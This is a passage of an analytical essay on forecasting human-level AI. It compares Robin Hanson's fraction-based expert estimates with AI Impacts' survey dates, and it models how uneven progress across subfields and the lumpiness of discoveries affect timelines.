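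A fourth wave followed in December 2024, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, reports that the analysis covers 1,580 respondents and that their combined forecast for HLMI had moved earlier, to 2042. The article discusses dates and risks but gives no result for the fractions. AI Impacts does not appear to have published that result for any survey after 2016.

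Some of the missing results may be fairly easy to produce. AI Impacts has released the anonymised responses to the 2023 survey, and it already breaks down the answers to one other question, about extremely bad outcomes, by whether people have spent 5, 10 or 20 years in their field. If the released data include the fractions, the same breakdown would show whether the answers of researchers with long careers still imply much longer waits. It would probably include far more than eight such researchers.

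## Is a fraction more trustworthy than a date?

AI researchers who are asked for a date usually put human-level AI a few decades away, but the fractions that Hanson collected imply a wait of centuries. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Hanson accepted that most researchers would say 40 or 50 years, but argued that the fractions deserve somewhat more trust than the dates.

### The argument from near and far thinking

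Hanson notes that researchers expect people to lose their jobs much later than they expect computers to be able to do nearly everything. Yet employers would presumably use machines that did everything more cheaply. Because two versions of roughly the same question get such different answers, he sees little reason to trust the 50-year figure.

Hanson explains the inconsistency with construal-level theory, a theory in social psychology that people tend to picture remote events abstractly and close ones in detail. When people think about remote events, in "far mode", he says they trust simple theories and neglect messy details. His example is a person who is sure of having a happy marriage one day but unsure whether their present relationship will survive the week.

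Researchers think in far mode when asked when AI in general will match people, but in near mode when asked about the past twenty years of work on their own problems, because they remember what they tried and failed to do. Hanson therefore considers their answers about the past a better basis for projection, as long as conditions stay similar. He also thinks long experience keeps people from reading too much into a single success, such as AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016. Veterans can list the simplifying assumptions that made such a problem easier.

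Many published psychology experiments support part of Hanson's argument by showing that distance makes people think more abstractly, although the true effect may be smaller because journals prefer to publish positive results. His argument also requires a separate claim, that concrete thinking makes technology forecasts more accurate. But people who plan their own projects in detail often finish late, and McCluskey points out in *AGI Timelines* that forecasters have made large errors by ignoring the outside view. Hanson avoids some of this danger by asking about past progress instead of a plan.

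Estimating a fraction also requires some far thinking. A roboticist can remember what robot hands could do twenty years ago, but to say that they have come 5 percent of the way, she must also imagine a hand as capable as a person's and judge how much work it would take. She has no memories of that work because nobody has done it. If far thinking makes people overlook obstacles, she may underestimate the total work and report too high a fraction. She could also overestimate it by counting twenty unsolved problems as separate obstacles when one new method would solve most of them.

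### How much the dates depend on the question

Hanson remembered the inconsistency between the two dates as a factor of about two, but it is larger in AI Impacts' surveys. The table shows when the combined forecasts reach a 50 percent chance of each milestone. The dates for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, and those for the newest come from Portfolio.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labor | Gap | Ratio of the two waits |
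|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years | 3.7 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years | 4.1 |

The gap has narrowed since 2022, but both expected waits have also become shorter, so researchers now expect full automation of labor to take about four times as long as HLMI. Slow adoption can't explain this, because both questions are about feasibility. Individual researchers didn't contradict themselves either, because AI Impacts put each question to a different, randomly chosen group. The groups had 1,714 and 774 people in 2023, so chance differences between them could hardly explain a 69-year gap.

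One difference between the questions fits Hanson's theory quite well. Before giving a date for full automation of labor, respondents had to estimate when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that they thought would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought about surgery have obstacles in mind, while those asked about "every task" straight away may not. However, this doesn't tell us which group was closer to the truth, because the first may have fixated on one job that is unusually hard to automate, and the second may have forgotten such jobs altogether.

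An even smaller change in wording also has a large effect. AI Impacts asks half of its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a 50 percent chance of arriving. It asks the other half for the probability that the milestone will arrive by each of several given years. In 2023, respondents who got the first version put HLMI 17 years away, and those who got the second put it 34 years away. Both versions described the same event, so different ideas about what "occupation" means can't explain the gap.

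The dates also depend on how the answers are combined. In 2016 the median respondent gave full automation of labor a 50 percent chance within 100 years. AI Impacts usually fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves, which gives 120 years instead. Respondents' backgrounds also seem to influence the dates. In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

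Specialist forecasters' dates have also moved a lot. *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander, 2023) describes how the combined forecast for a fairly easy version of general AI changed on Metaculus, a website where people compete to make accurate predictions. It began at 2055, fell to 2033 after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, rose by about 15 years, and then fell further than before in 2022. Ajeya Cotra's estimate, based on a detailed model of the computing power needed, moved from 2052 to 2040 in two years. Some of these changes may have been sensible responses to news. The 15 years that Metaculus users added back are harder to defend, and Alexander could find almost no reason for them.

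Individual forecasters also change their minds. The Mother Jones article *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, as saying that AI's rapid self-improvement seems to be coming in 2027 "after all".

### Are fractions any steadier?

In the 2016 survey, fractions and dates both gave a median wait of 40 years. If asking researchers about their own areas were enough to bring the obstacles to mind, the fractions should have implied a longer wait than the dates. So the wording of the question can't by itself explain why Hanson's figure was about ten times as long.

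There is also no sign in the 2023 survey that asking researchers about their own areas made them more cautious. The journal version of the paper by Grace and colleagues, published in October 2025, projects from that survey's fractions that the median respondent's area would reach human level in 19 years. That is slightly sooner than the 24 years to HLMI and far sooner than the 93 years to full automation of labor. The 19 and 24 years are compatible, because one would expect a single area to reach human level before machines can do everything. This projection corrects the statement above that AI Impacts had published none after 2016.

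The fractions were also no more stable over time than the dates. If the pace of progress were constant, the finishing date projected from the fractions should not change between surveys. The median projection was about 2056 in the 2016 survey and about 2042 in the 2023 survey. The forecast for HLMI moved earlier by the same 14 years, from 2061 to 2047. Faster progress could have caused both changes, or both could reflect the general mood after the release of ChatGPT.

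Hanson could reply that these surveys asked the wrong people, since his argument concerns researchers with twenty years in an area. The fractions given by the few veterans in the 2016 sample did imply much longer waits, while seniority made little difference to the dates that researchers gave directly. Veterans may know about obstacles that the date question doesn't prompt them to consider. But the same pattern would appear if respondents ignored the elapsed time, so it gives Hanson only limited support.

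### Formal surveys or conversations with experts?

Alexander complained on Slate Star Codex in 2016 that Hanson trusted informal conversations over published surveys. He called this an extreme example of "isolated demands for rigor", meaning strict standards that a person applies only to claims he doesn't want to accept.

McCluskey's reply links to the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) as an example of the data that Hanson rejected. The survey took place in 2012 and 2013, and 2025 is the date of a recent online posting. McCluskey also notes that Bostrom had treated the same experts much as Hanson did. The experts expected human-level AI to take decades to become superintelligent, but Bostrom concentrated on a much faster transition in his book *Superintelligence*.

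Alexander is right about sampling. Hanson has no response rate and no list of people he might have asked, so nobody can tell how unusual his respondents were. For its 2023 survey, by contrast, AI Impacts collected the names of everyone who had published at six major venues the year before, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got answers from 15 percent of them.

However, careful sampling doesn't fix a bad question. The 17-year and 34-year answers came from the same sample, and a larger one would only have measured the disagreement more precisely. Formal surveys also miss some of the people whose opinions matter most here. In 2023, researchers with more than 1,000 citations were only 69 percent as likely to take part as the average person contacted, so the survey probably underrepresented the veterans Hanson wanted to hear from.

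Portfolio reports that for the newest survey, AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses. It analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. The survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. Their answers might well have made the estimated date earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may overrepresent people who are optimistic about their field. This warning also applies to Hanson's sample, since people who lose faith in an area are less likely to spend twenty years in it.

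McCluskey thinks it is a mistake to ask whether Hanson or Alexander has the better method. He went back to the forecasting advice of Philip Tetlock and Nate Silver and found no promise that either more rigorous sampling or sticking strictly to the outside view wins forecasting contests. Tetlock recommends balancing the outside view with the inside view, which reasons from the details of the case. McCluskey concludes that people should welcome both approaches and look for more. He estimated a 15 percent chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of ordinary AI, given Hanson's assumptions about emulations.

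The methods can be combined by averaging their probabilities rather than their predicted years. Suppose someone gives equal weight to the newest survey, which puts the chance of HLMI by 2042 at 50 percent, and to Hanson's projection, which leaves almost no chance of it by then. The combined chance is about 25 percent. A government might prepare seriously for that chance, even while giving half the weight to Hanson's projection that HLMI is centuries away.

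Alexander has since moved away from both kinds of survey. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives a 50 percent chance that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, based largely on measured trends in AI capabilities.

### How dated forecasts have turned out

One clear advantage of dates over fractions is that people can check them. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023 and concluded that the panel had no consistent bias. He counted six milestones that came earlier than the median forecast and six that came later or were overdue, although his table seems to have seven or eight in the second group. The only result outside the panel's 90 percent range was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry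 Birds.

The 2022 panel answered the same questions and did much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than its median forecasts and none came later. This score is less informative than it looks, because the earliest date on the panel's list was 2024, so no milestone could have come later than forecast by the time Alexander graded them. The more serious failure is that eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90 percent range. The order in which the panel expected the milestones also barely correlated with the actual order (0.1 to 0.2).

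AI had already reached some of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. An AI program beat top poker players in 2019, but the panel expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which the panel had placed four to ten years away. Deciding when AI has reached a milestone takes some judgement. For example, Alexander counts speech transcription as achieved when he grades the 2016 panel but not when he grades the 2022 panel.

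The good result from 2016 may be partly due to luck. The panel's median date was 2026, exactly ten years after the survey, for 15 of the 32 milestones, including all six milestones that came early. In 2022 the median was exactly five years away for 16 of the 32. Researchers apparently chose a round number that suited a moderately hard problem. The median forecast also moved three years later between the two surveys, about halfway between keeping the same date and staying the same number of years away.

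Recent forecasts have again tended to underestimate the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions about the previous eighteen months. He found that experienced forecasters of world events and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

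This record weakens the idea that concrete questions are enough to produce good forecasts. Folding laundry is a much more concrete goal than human-level AI, yet the 2022 panel was badly wrong about many such goals. But most of its members were not specialists in the tasks they judged, and nobody asked them to look back over twenty years. A poker researcher would surely have known about the 2019 result. The panel's mistakes about the present are therefore a reason to ask people about their own areas, as Hanson did.

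Specialists still have to judge how much remains, and we can't use the milestone record to check how well they do that. No event shows whether a subfield had come 5 percent of the way to human level by 2012. If that took twenty years, the subfield would reach 8.5 percent by 2026 at a constant pace, but someone would have to estimate its actual progress then too.

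## Why do differences between subfields lengthen the estimate for broadly capable systems?

Hanson estimates that at past rates a typical subfield needs two to four centuries to reach human level, "and thus even longer in most subfields". The last phrase makes sense as a claim about how long it takes until most subfields have reached human level, since only about half can be slower than the typical one. When the typical subfield reaches human level, about half of the others will still fall short, so a machine that needs those too will take longer to build.

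### From the typical subfield to the last one

Suppose AI has n subfields, and subfield i reaches human level after Tᵢ years. Sort these times from shortest to longest. If a broadly capable system needs a share q of the subfields, it has to wait for the one at position qn in the list, rounded up. This time is the q-quantile of the arrival times. If the system needs half of the subfields, the quantile is the median. If it needs all of them, it is the maximum:

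years until the system = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

Twelve of the answers that Hanson collected show how much q matters. They exclude the UAI group and Margaret Boden, who named no subfield, and count constraint satisfaction once, although two people answered for it. If progress continued at a constant pace, the years needed to reach human level, counted from when each person answered, would be 0, 80, 180 (three times), 380 (four times), 1,980 (twice) and 3,980.

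| Share of subfields the system needs | Subfields | Years remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 1 | 0 |
| A quarter | 3 | 180 |
| Half | 6 | 380 |
| Three quarters | 9 | 380 |
| Nine tenths | 11 | at least 1,980 |
| All | 12 | at least 3,980 |

Raising the requirement from half of the subfields to three quarters adds no time to the estimate, because four researchers gave the same answer of 5 percent. Including the last three subfields, which are computer-assisted training, robotic grasping and explanations that humans can understand, adds 1,600 years. Some of the times for these three are lower limits, since researchers gave answers such as "less than 0.5 percent".

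The right value of q depends on the kind of system whose arrival is being estimated. HLMI requires machines to do every task, so it calls for the maximum q, at least over the subfields that human work draws on. A system that could do most office work might need far fewer subfields.

The maximum also assumes that researchers work on all the subfields at the same time. *unsolved research problems on the road to agi*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems, including continual learning and reliability, and bases the time to artificial general intelligence (AGI) on how long each one takes to solve. If researchers can solve the six in parallel, the wait is the longest of these times, but it grows to the sum of all six if each solution depends on the one before.

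### A model with ten subfields

Twelve answers are too few to show how much of this is chance, but a simple model helps. Suppose a broadly capable system needs human-level ability in ten subfields, and the times to reach it are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Let the median be 300 years, the middle of Hanson's range, and the standard deviation of the natural logarithms be 1. About two thirds of subfields then take between 110 and 815 years. Hanson's answers vary slightly more. For the eleven unfinished subfields in the sample, the standard deviation of the logarithms is about 1.2 if we treat the lower limits as exact.

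If F(t) is the chance that one subfield has arrived by time t, the chance that all ten have arrived is F(t)¹⁰. At 300 years, the median for each subfield, this is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The chance for all ten reaches 50 percent when F(t) is 0.5^(1/10), or about 93.3 percent, which a bell curve reaches about 1.5 standard deviations above its centre. The median wait for the last subfield is therefore about 300 × e^1.5, or 1,340 years. This is more than four times the median for each subfield, only because the system has to wait for the slowest of the ten.

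The estimate depends on how finely one divides AI. The median wait for the last subfield is about 930 years with five subfields, about 1,860 with twenty and about 2,700 with fifty. Nobody knows the correct number of subfields. Someone could count language as one subfield, or count translation, summarising and question answering separately, and AI's progress would be the same. The parts of a divided subfield would probably advance together, though, so dividing it should lengthen the estimate less than these figures suggest.

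Errors in the answers also lengthen the estimated wait for the last subfield. Some of the spread comes from disagreement between researchers, such as Cardie and Kautz on language, so the subfield with the longest estimate is likely to be one whose researcher was unusually pessimistic. If half of the variance in the model is error of this kind, the real differences between subfields are smaller, and the median wait for the last falls from 1,340 years to about 870.

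Independence is the least realistic assumption. Cheaper computers or better programming tools would help many subfields at once, and Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, cite two studies that found many abilities of AI systems to be highly correlated with the computation used in training. The next table keeps the median and spread of each subfield the same but lets the logarithms of the arrival times move together:

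| Correlation between subfields | Median wait for the first of ten | Median wait for the last of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 years | 1,340 years |
| 0.25 | 81 years | 1,120 years |
| 0.5 | 102 years | 880 years |
| 0.8 | 151 years | 600 years |
| 1 | 300 years | 300 years |

Even with a correlation of 0.8 between subfields, the wait for the last subfield to reach human-level performance is twice as long as the wait for the typical one. The gap disappears only if all subfields reach that level at the same time.

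A speedup shared by all the subfields can leave the ratio between their waits unchanged. If faster computers doubled the pace everywhere, the wait for half of Hanson's twelve subfields would fall from 380 years to 190, and the wait for all of them from 3,980 to 1,990. The slowest would still take more than ten times as long as the typical one. Continuing acceleration, however, shortens long waits proportionally more than short ones. If the pace in every subfield doubles every twenty years, an answer of 5 percent implies 68 more years and an answer of 0.5 percent implies about 133. Waiting for the slowest subfield then adds 65 years instead of 3,600. Slow subfields therefore give someone who expects steady acceleration much less reason to lengthen the estimate.

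### Rival methods and necessary tasks

The last subfield to finish delays a broadly capable system only if the system needs that subfield. McCluskey argues in *AGI Timelines* that success with one method can make rival methods unnecessary. For subfields that are tasks AI has to solve, such as vision, he thinks it is reasonable to look at the median, though he can imagine that the slower ones matter more.

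If the subfields are all rival strategies and one success is enough, the relevant time is that of the fastest subfield. In the model with ten independent subfields, this is about 67 years, compared with 1,340 if all ten must succeed. That is a difference of a factor of twenty, while using 5 percent instead of 10 percent as the typical answer changes the estimate by a factor of about two.

One result in Hanson's sample is a reason not to use the shortest subfield estimate for broadly capable systems. According to Faltings, constraint satisfaction had already passed human level by 1993, but the success of this method didn't make research on language or robotics unnecessary. A program that fills in timetables doesn't work on enough other tasks to replace the methods used for them.

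McCluskey's distinction between methods and tasks can be applied roughly to the twelve answers. Constraint satisfaction, constraint reasoning, knowledge representation and big data analysis are mainly methods, and the other eight are mainly tasks, although analogical reasoning could go in either group. The median is 180 years for the methods and 380 for the tasks. These medians correspond to answers of 10 and 5 percent, a small difference given so few answers. But the three slowest subfields are all tasks. If the methods are left out because they might become obsolete, the projection for a system that needs three quarters of the remaining subfields rises from 380 years to at least 1,980.

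It can shorten the projection considerably in a different way. Researchers can usually approach the same task with several methods, and they need only one of them to work. The task then arrives with its fastest method, and the system arrives with its slowest task:

years until the system = the maximum over tasks of (the minimum over methods for that task)

If each of the ten tasks in the model can be solved by either of two methods, and the methods have independent arrival times with a median of 300 years, the median wait for the whole system falls from 1,340 years to about 570. With three methods per task, it falls to about 380 years, not much longer than the median wait for a single method.

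This correction applies when an expert reports slow progress in a single method, such as genetic algorithms, because another method may well overtake it. But a researcher who reports slow progress on a whole problem, such as language, has presumably already counted what others achieved with different methods. Most of the low answers in Hanson's sample are of this second kind. Rival methods can also fail for the same reason, such as a lack of data, and then adding another method helps little.

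### How uneven is AI today?

Hendrycks and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how uneven one AI system's abilities can be. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they use ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results. Each domain counts for 10 percent of the total score.

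The tests are fairly ordinary. For long-term memory storage, for instance, a model might have to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities such as motor skills, so slow progress in robotics or grasping would not delay AGI under their definition.

They scored two OpenAI language models, GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5 (August 2025). The table gives each score as a percentage of the maximum for that domain. The last column is a projection that assumes scores keep changing at the same pace as they did between the two models.

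| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Years remaining from August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% | 2.4 |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% | 0 |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% | 7.2 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% | no progress |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% | no progress |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% | 3.6 |
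| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% | 1.6 |
| Speed | 30% | 30% | no progress |
| Average | 27% | 57% | 3.4 |

The average more than doubled, while the weakest domain stayed at zero. If progress continued at the same pace, the average would reach 100 percent in early 2029 and the median domain in the second half of 2028. Seven of the ten domains would reach 100 percent by late 2032, but the other three never would. As with Hanson's twelve answers, the projected wait is far longer for the last domain than for a typical one, although the typical wait is 3 years here and 380 in Hanson's data.

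These dates are rough because they are based on two models and on scores in whole points. The projection for general knowledge, for instance, depends on a one-point gain. The tests also group different skills together. For example, GPT-5 was fast at reading, writing and arithmetic, but got no credit for the other speed tests, several of which require handling images or sound.

A score of zero also doesn't mean that a domain will improve slowly. GPT-4 scored zero in four domains. Three of them rose to between 40 and 70 percent in under two and a half years, and the fourth, long-term memory storage, was still at zero in the later model. Researchers may put extra effort into whatever is holding their systems back, so the weakest domain at one time is not necessarily the last to reach human level.

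These scores are now more than a year old. The website of Hendrycks and colleagues gives results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, September 2026) still uses the GPT-5 scores to represent the frontier. The table shows how uneven a leading system was in 2025, but newer systems may have a different profile.

### One number for ten domains

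Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, but their total is a simple average, so excellent scores in nine domains can hide complete failure in the tenth. They acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 percent but no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting the full profile along with the total. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) likewise asks whether a system that can't retain anything between sessions could count as generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere.

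Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, makes the averaging stricter. For n domain scores sᵢ he uses the generalised mean:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

This is the ordinary average at p = 1, the geometric mean at p = 0 and the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls, low scores count for more, and as p approaches minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati calculates that GPT-5 scores 58 percent on the ordinary average (he used a total one point above the published 57), 16 percent on the geometric mean and about 0 on the harmonic mean. His measure averages the results from p = −1 to p = 1 and gives 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

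The 16 percent is less informative than it looks because it depends heavily on the number Fourati substitutes for a zero. The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so he replaces the zero with one millionth of human level. Using 1 percent of human level instead would have given about 39 percent. He considers the strict minimum impractical because it changes only when the weakest domain improves. That is a real drawback for a progress score, but it may be correct for a forecast if the system can't do without that domain.

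The choice of domains matters as much as the formula. Jolakoski and colleagues combine the scores into a single ratio to human ability, which is 0.54 for GPT-5. Leaving out the two long-term memory domains raises it to 0.72, while adding vision and hearing, which they normally exclude, changes it by at most 0.03. Dividing domains into smaller parts lowers the score. Within on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5 got full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, which means working out an unstated rule from feedback. Fourati finds that its score in this domain falls from 70 percent to 19 percent under a weighted geometric mean of the parts.

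According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the list of abilities comes from an established theory, but the weights and the rule for combining domains are still a matter of choice. Hanson's method has the same problem. Neither the experts' fractions nor the domain scores can show how many weak areas a system can have and still count as broadly capable, so q has to come from another source, such as a study of which abilities particular jobs require.

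### Can strong subfields make up for weak ones?

Progress in one subfield can speed up another. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) gives the example of Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns. Leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. This suggests that they had more trouble seeing the patterns than reasoning about them, so better perception could raise their results in both perception and reasoning.

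Even modest help of this kind greatly shortens the wait for the slowest subfield, which benefits from every earlier success. If the pace in all the remaining subfields rises by 10 percent each time one of Hanson's unfinished subfields reaches human level, the wait for the last falls from 3,980 years to about 1,825. With a 20 percent rise each time, it falls to about 955. The wait for half of the subfields falls much less, from 380 years to about 310 with the 10 percent rise and 260 with the 20 percent rise. However, the fractions that researchers reported already include any help their subfields received in the past, so only additional help would shorten the projection.

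Subfields that don't exist yet could lengthen the estimate. AI Impacts gave two reasons why its choice of the median subfield might be wrong. A few subfields might reach human level much earlier than the rest, and people might already count the result as AGI, which would make the median too late. Or AGI might require subfields that nobody works in yet, which would make the median too early. Such subfields have no experts to survey and may have made no progress at all.

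The memory score shows how a survey can miss an important ability. None of the people Hanson asked worked on how a system could keep learning from its experiences, the domain in which GPT-5 scored zero. In the 2016 survey, the closest area that respondents named was online learning, in which a program updates itself as new data arrive. The problem was known in both cases, but it had little weight in a median across established research areas.

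People can also work around an AI's weak areas. A clinic could use a system that reads scans well but keeps no memory of patients from one day to the next, as long as a nurse supplies their histories each morning. Such a system might be valuable long before the slowest subfield reaches human level. It wouldn't count as HLMI, which requires unaided machines, but it would change many jobs. A forecast of when AI will greatly affect work can therefore use a lower q than a forecast of HLMI.

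Developers can sometimes use software to make up for a model's poor memory. They give the model a long record of earlier work to read at the start of each session, or let it search a database when its own recall is unreliable. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long records are expensive and fail when a task requires days or weeks of accumulated context, and that anyone who mistakes the workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI will arrive. A forecast of HLMI, though, doesn't depend on whether a machine keeps its memories inside the model or in a file, provided it does the task as well and as cheaply as a person would.

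In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd disagrees with the claim that AI models already have enough raw intelligence and need only the right software around them, because some of the gaps seem to be in raw skills. Even if the claim were right, he adds, building that software would be a large part of the challenge, so its absence would still be a reason to say AGI hasn't arrived.

Khoja and Hiscott base their forecast on the weak domains instead of the average. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close most of the gaps. For example, GPT-5 lost many points on memory retrieval because it hallucinated, but Anthropic's Claude models hallucinated far less and came close to human rates. The lack of progress in that row of the table therefore reflects OpenAI's models more than the whole field. For long-term memory storage, they think researchers need a breakthrough, probably about as big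 as OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.

Khoja gives a 50 percent chance that a company will release a model with a total above 95 percent by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. In a note on a later repost of his article with Hiscott, he says newer models have made him more confident in this forecast. A model with full marks in nine domains would still need more than half of the marks in the tenth to pass this threshold, so it couldn't pass without substantial long-term memory.

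A constant-pace projection gives no date for that domain, because GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero in it. Khoja's dates depend on his judgement that the missing breakthrough is close to ideas researchers already have. He may be right, but this is an inside view of one unsolved problem, whereas Hanson tried to forecast from past progress.

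## Does the forecast need there to be no unifying theory of intelligence?

Khoja and Hiscott expect a single breakthrough to fix one weak domain. A bigger discovery could raise ability in most subfields at once, which would make nearly all the projections from Hanson's sample too long. His forecast therefore depends on progress coming mostly from many small discoveries that each help only one or a few areas.

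The reported fractions already include the past effect of shared advances such as cheaper computers, so these advances don't undermine the projections by themselves. The projections fail if a future shared advance is much larger than the ones researchers had seen.

Asking more people gives little protection against this. Suppose the projection for one subfield has a typical error σ, and any two subfields' errors have a correlation ρ. The average over n subfields then has a typical error of:

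σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If the errors are independent, averaging twelve subfields cuts the error to 29 percent of σ. If the correlation is 0.5, averaging twelve only cuts it to 74 percent, and no number of subfields can bring it below 71 percent. A discovery that speeds up everything makes all the projections wrong in the same direction, so averaging doesn't cancel their errors.

### How lumpiness changes the odds

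Lumpiness is the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances instead of many small ones. Hanson told AI Impacts in 2019 that lumpiness greatly affects the chance of human-level AI arriving surprisingly early. If human-level AI needs a single discovery that could come at any time, and the average wait is 200 years, the chance of it arriving is about half a percent every year, including next year. If it needs a great many small discoveries and the average wait is the same, it will take about 200 years, perhaps 10 percent more or less.

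A simple model covers the cases between these two. Suppose human-level AI requires a certain number of equally large advances, which arrive at random at a constant average rate, and the average wait for all of them is 200 years.

| Advances needed | Chance of finishing within 20 years | Chance of finishing within 50 years | Typical deviation from 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 22% | 200 years |
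| 2 | 1.8% | 9% | 141 years |
| 10 | about 1 in 9 million | 0.03% | 63 years |
| 100 | practically none | practically none | 20 years |

Hanson's "10 percent more or less" matches the last row. Even ten advances make an early arrival very unlikely if the average wait is 200 years. But that figure is an assumption of the model, and someone who believes in a few large advances will usually also doubt that past progress is a good guide to the average.

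### Hanson's case for many small tools

Hanson's view of intelligence starts from his claim that most of the value in tools comes from specific tools rather than general ones. If each innovation improves one tool by some percentage, most innovations will make little difference overall, because most tools account for only a small share of the total value.

Hanson's blog post *Irreducible Detail* applies this to the mind. It lists several areas where good general theories exist but don't capture the details. In cryptography, for example, there are so many possible codes, and so many ways to find weaknesses in them, that a general way to break all codes seems out of reach, and a codebreaker has to know a lot about particular codes. Hanson thinks that brains, similarly, are smart mainly because they contain many powerful modules, none of them fully general, and use many of them for each task.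 The architecture that organises the modules makes some difference, but usually a small one compared with having more and better modules.

His second argument comes from the history of innovation. He recalls a record of the best locomotive at each time since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Big ideas also tend to need many small ones before they work, which spreads their effect over time. He accepts that AlphaGo was a large jump, but says that jumps of that size had appeared throughout about seventy years of computing. He also cites an analysis in which AlphaGo was ahead of the trend over time, but on trend after accounting for its computing power.

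Hanson considers citations one of the most concrete measures of lumpiness. A few papers in each field are cited very often, but they receive a fairly small share of the field's total citations. The distribution is about the same in every academic field, including mathematics, where one might expect a few powerful results to dominate.

Finally, Hanson relies on what he has read about human evolution. In his account, human brains have much the same architecture as chimpanzee brains, with modest improvements in abilities such as watching others, copying them and controlling fine movements. Together these improvements passed a threshold at which people could accumulate culture, which produced the rest of the human advantage over chimpanzees.

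### Yudkowsky's case for a few large insights

The main opponent of this view has been Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He and Hanson argued on their shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and the institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). They disagree mainly about whether one AI could improve itself so quickly that it outcompetes the rest of the world ("foom"). But much of the argument is about what makes a mind powerful, and that part also applies to Hanson's projection.

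Yudkowsky thinks that intelligence is mostly architecture, the machinery for learning and reasoning, and that this architecture is mostly deep insights. He points out that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, most of which he regards as junk, and that its roughly 30,000 genes have to build the whole body. He concludes that the brain's design must be fairly compact. In 2011, he guessed from what cognitive science had already explained that about ten more major insights were needed, and certainly not a thousand.

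He also compares humans with chimpanzees. The two lineages separated about five million years ago, which he considers too little time for evolution to build much complex new machinery. Yet chimpanzees do no science. They have useful skills that people lack, such as fishing for ants with a branch, but no amount of such knowledge makes up for the piece of architecture they lack.

Yudkowsky expects AI to develop as chemistry did. Alchemists memorised many things one could do with acids and probably thought their work was very difficult. Once scientists understood atoms and molecules, much of it became easier. A survey asking alchemists what fraction of the way to their goal they had come would have been a poor guide to the next century of chemistry.

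Hanson replied by comparing minds to cities. If someone built a new city in the desert with better roads and pipes than New York's, few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for the people and businesses already in it. He thought that minds similarly need a large stock of knowledge and routines, and that good design adds little without it. He accepted that some insights are powerful, but asked how often they occur and how many AI would need. He didn't find the record so far encouraging.

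The genome argument is weaker than it looks, because the size of the genome limits only the complexity of the brain at birth. An adult has also had decades of learning, much of it from other people. A compact design could still need an enormous amount of content before it was useful, as Hanson believed.

### Do citations measure jumps in ability?

A basic problem with Hanson's citation argument is that finding the same distribution in mathematics, medicine and computer science could mean either that progress is equally lumpy in all of them or that citations don't measure how lumpy it is. Hanson allowed in the 2019 interview that lumpiness may vary between fields "in some more fundamental sense". Citation habits could produce the same distribution in every field even if the lumpiness of discoveries differs, because a paper that already has many citations is more likely to get another.

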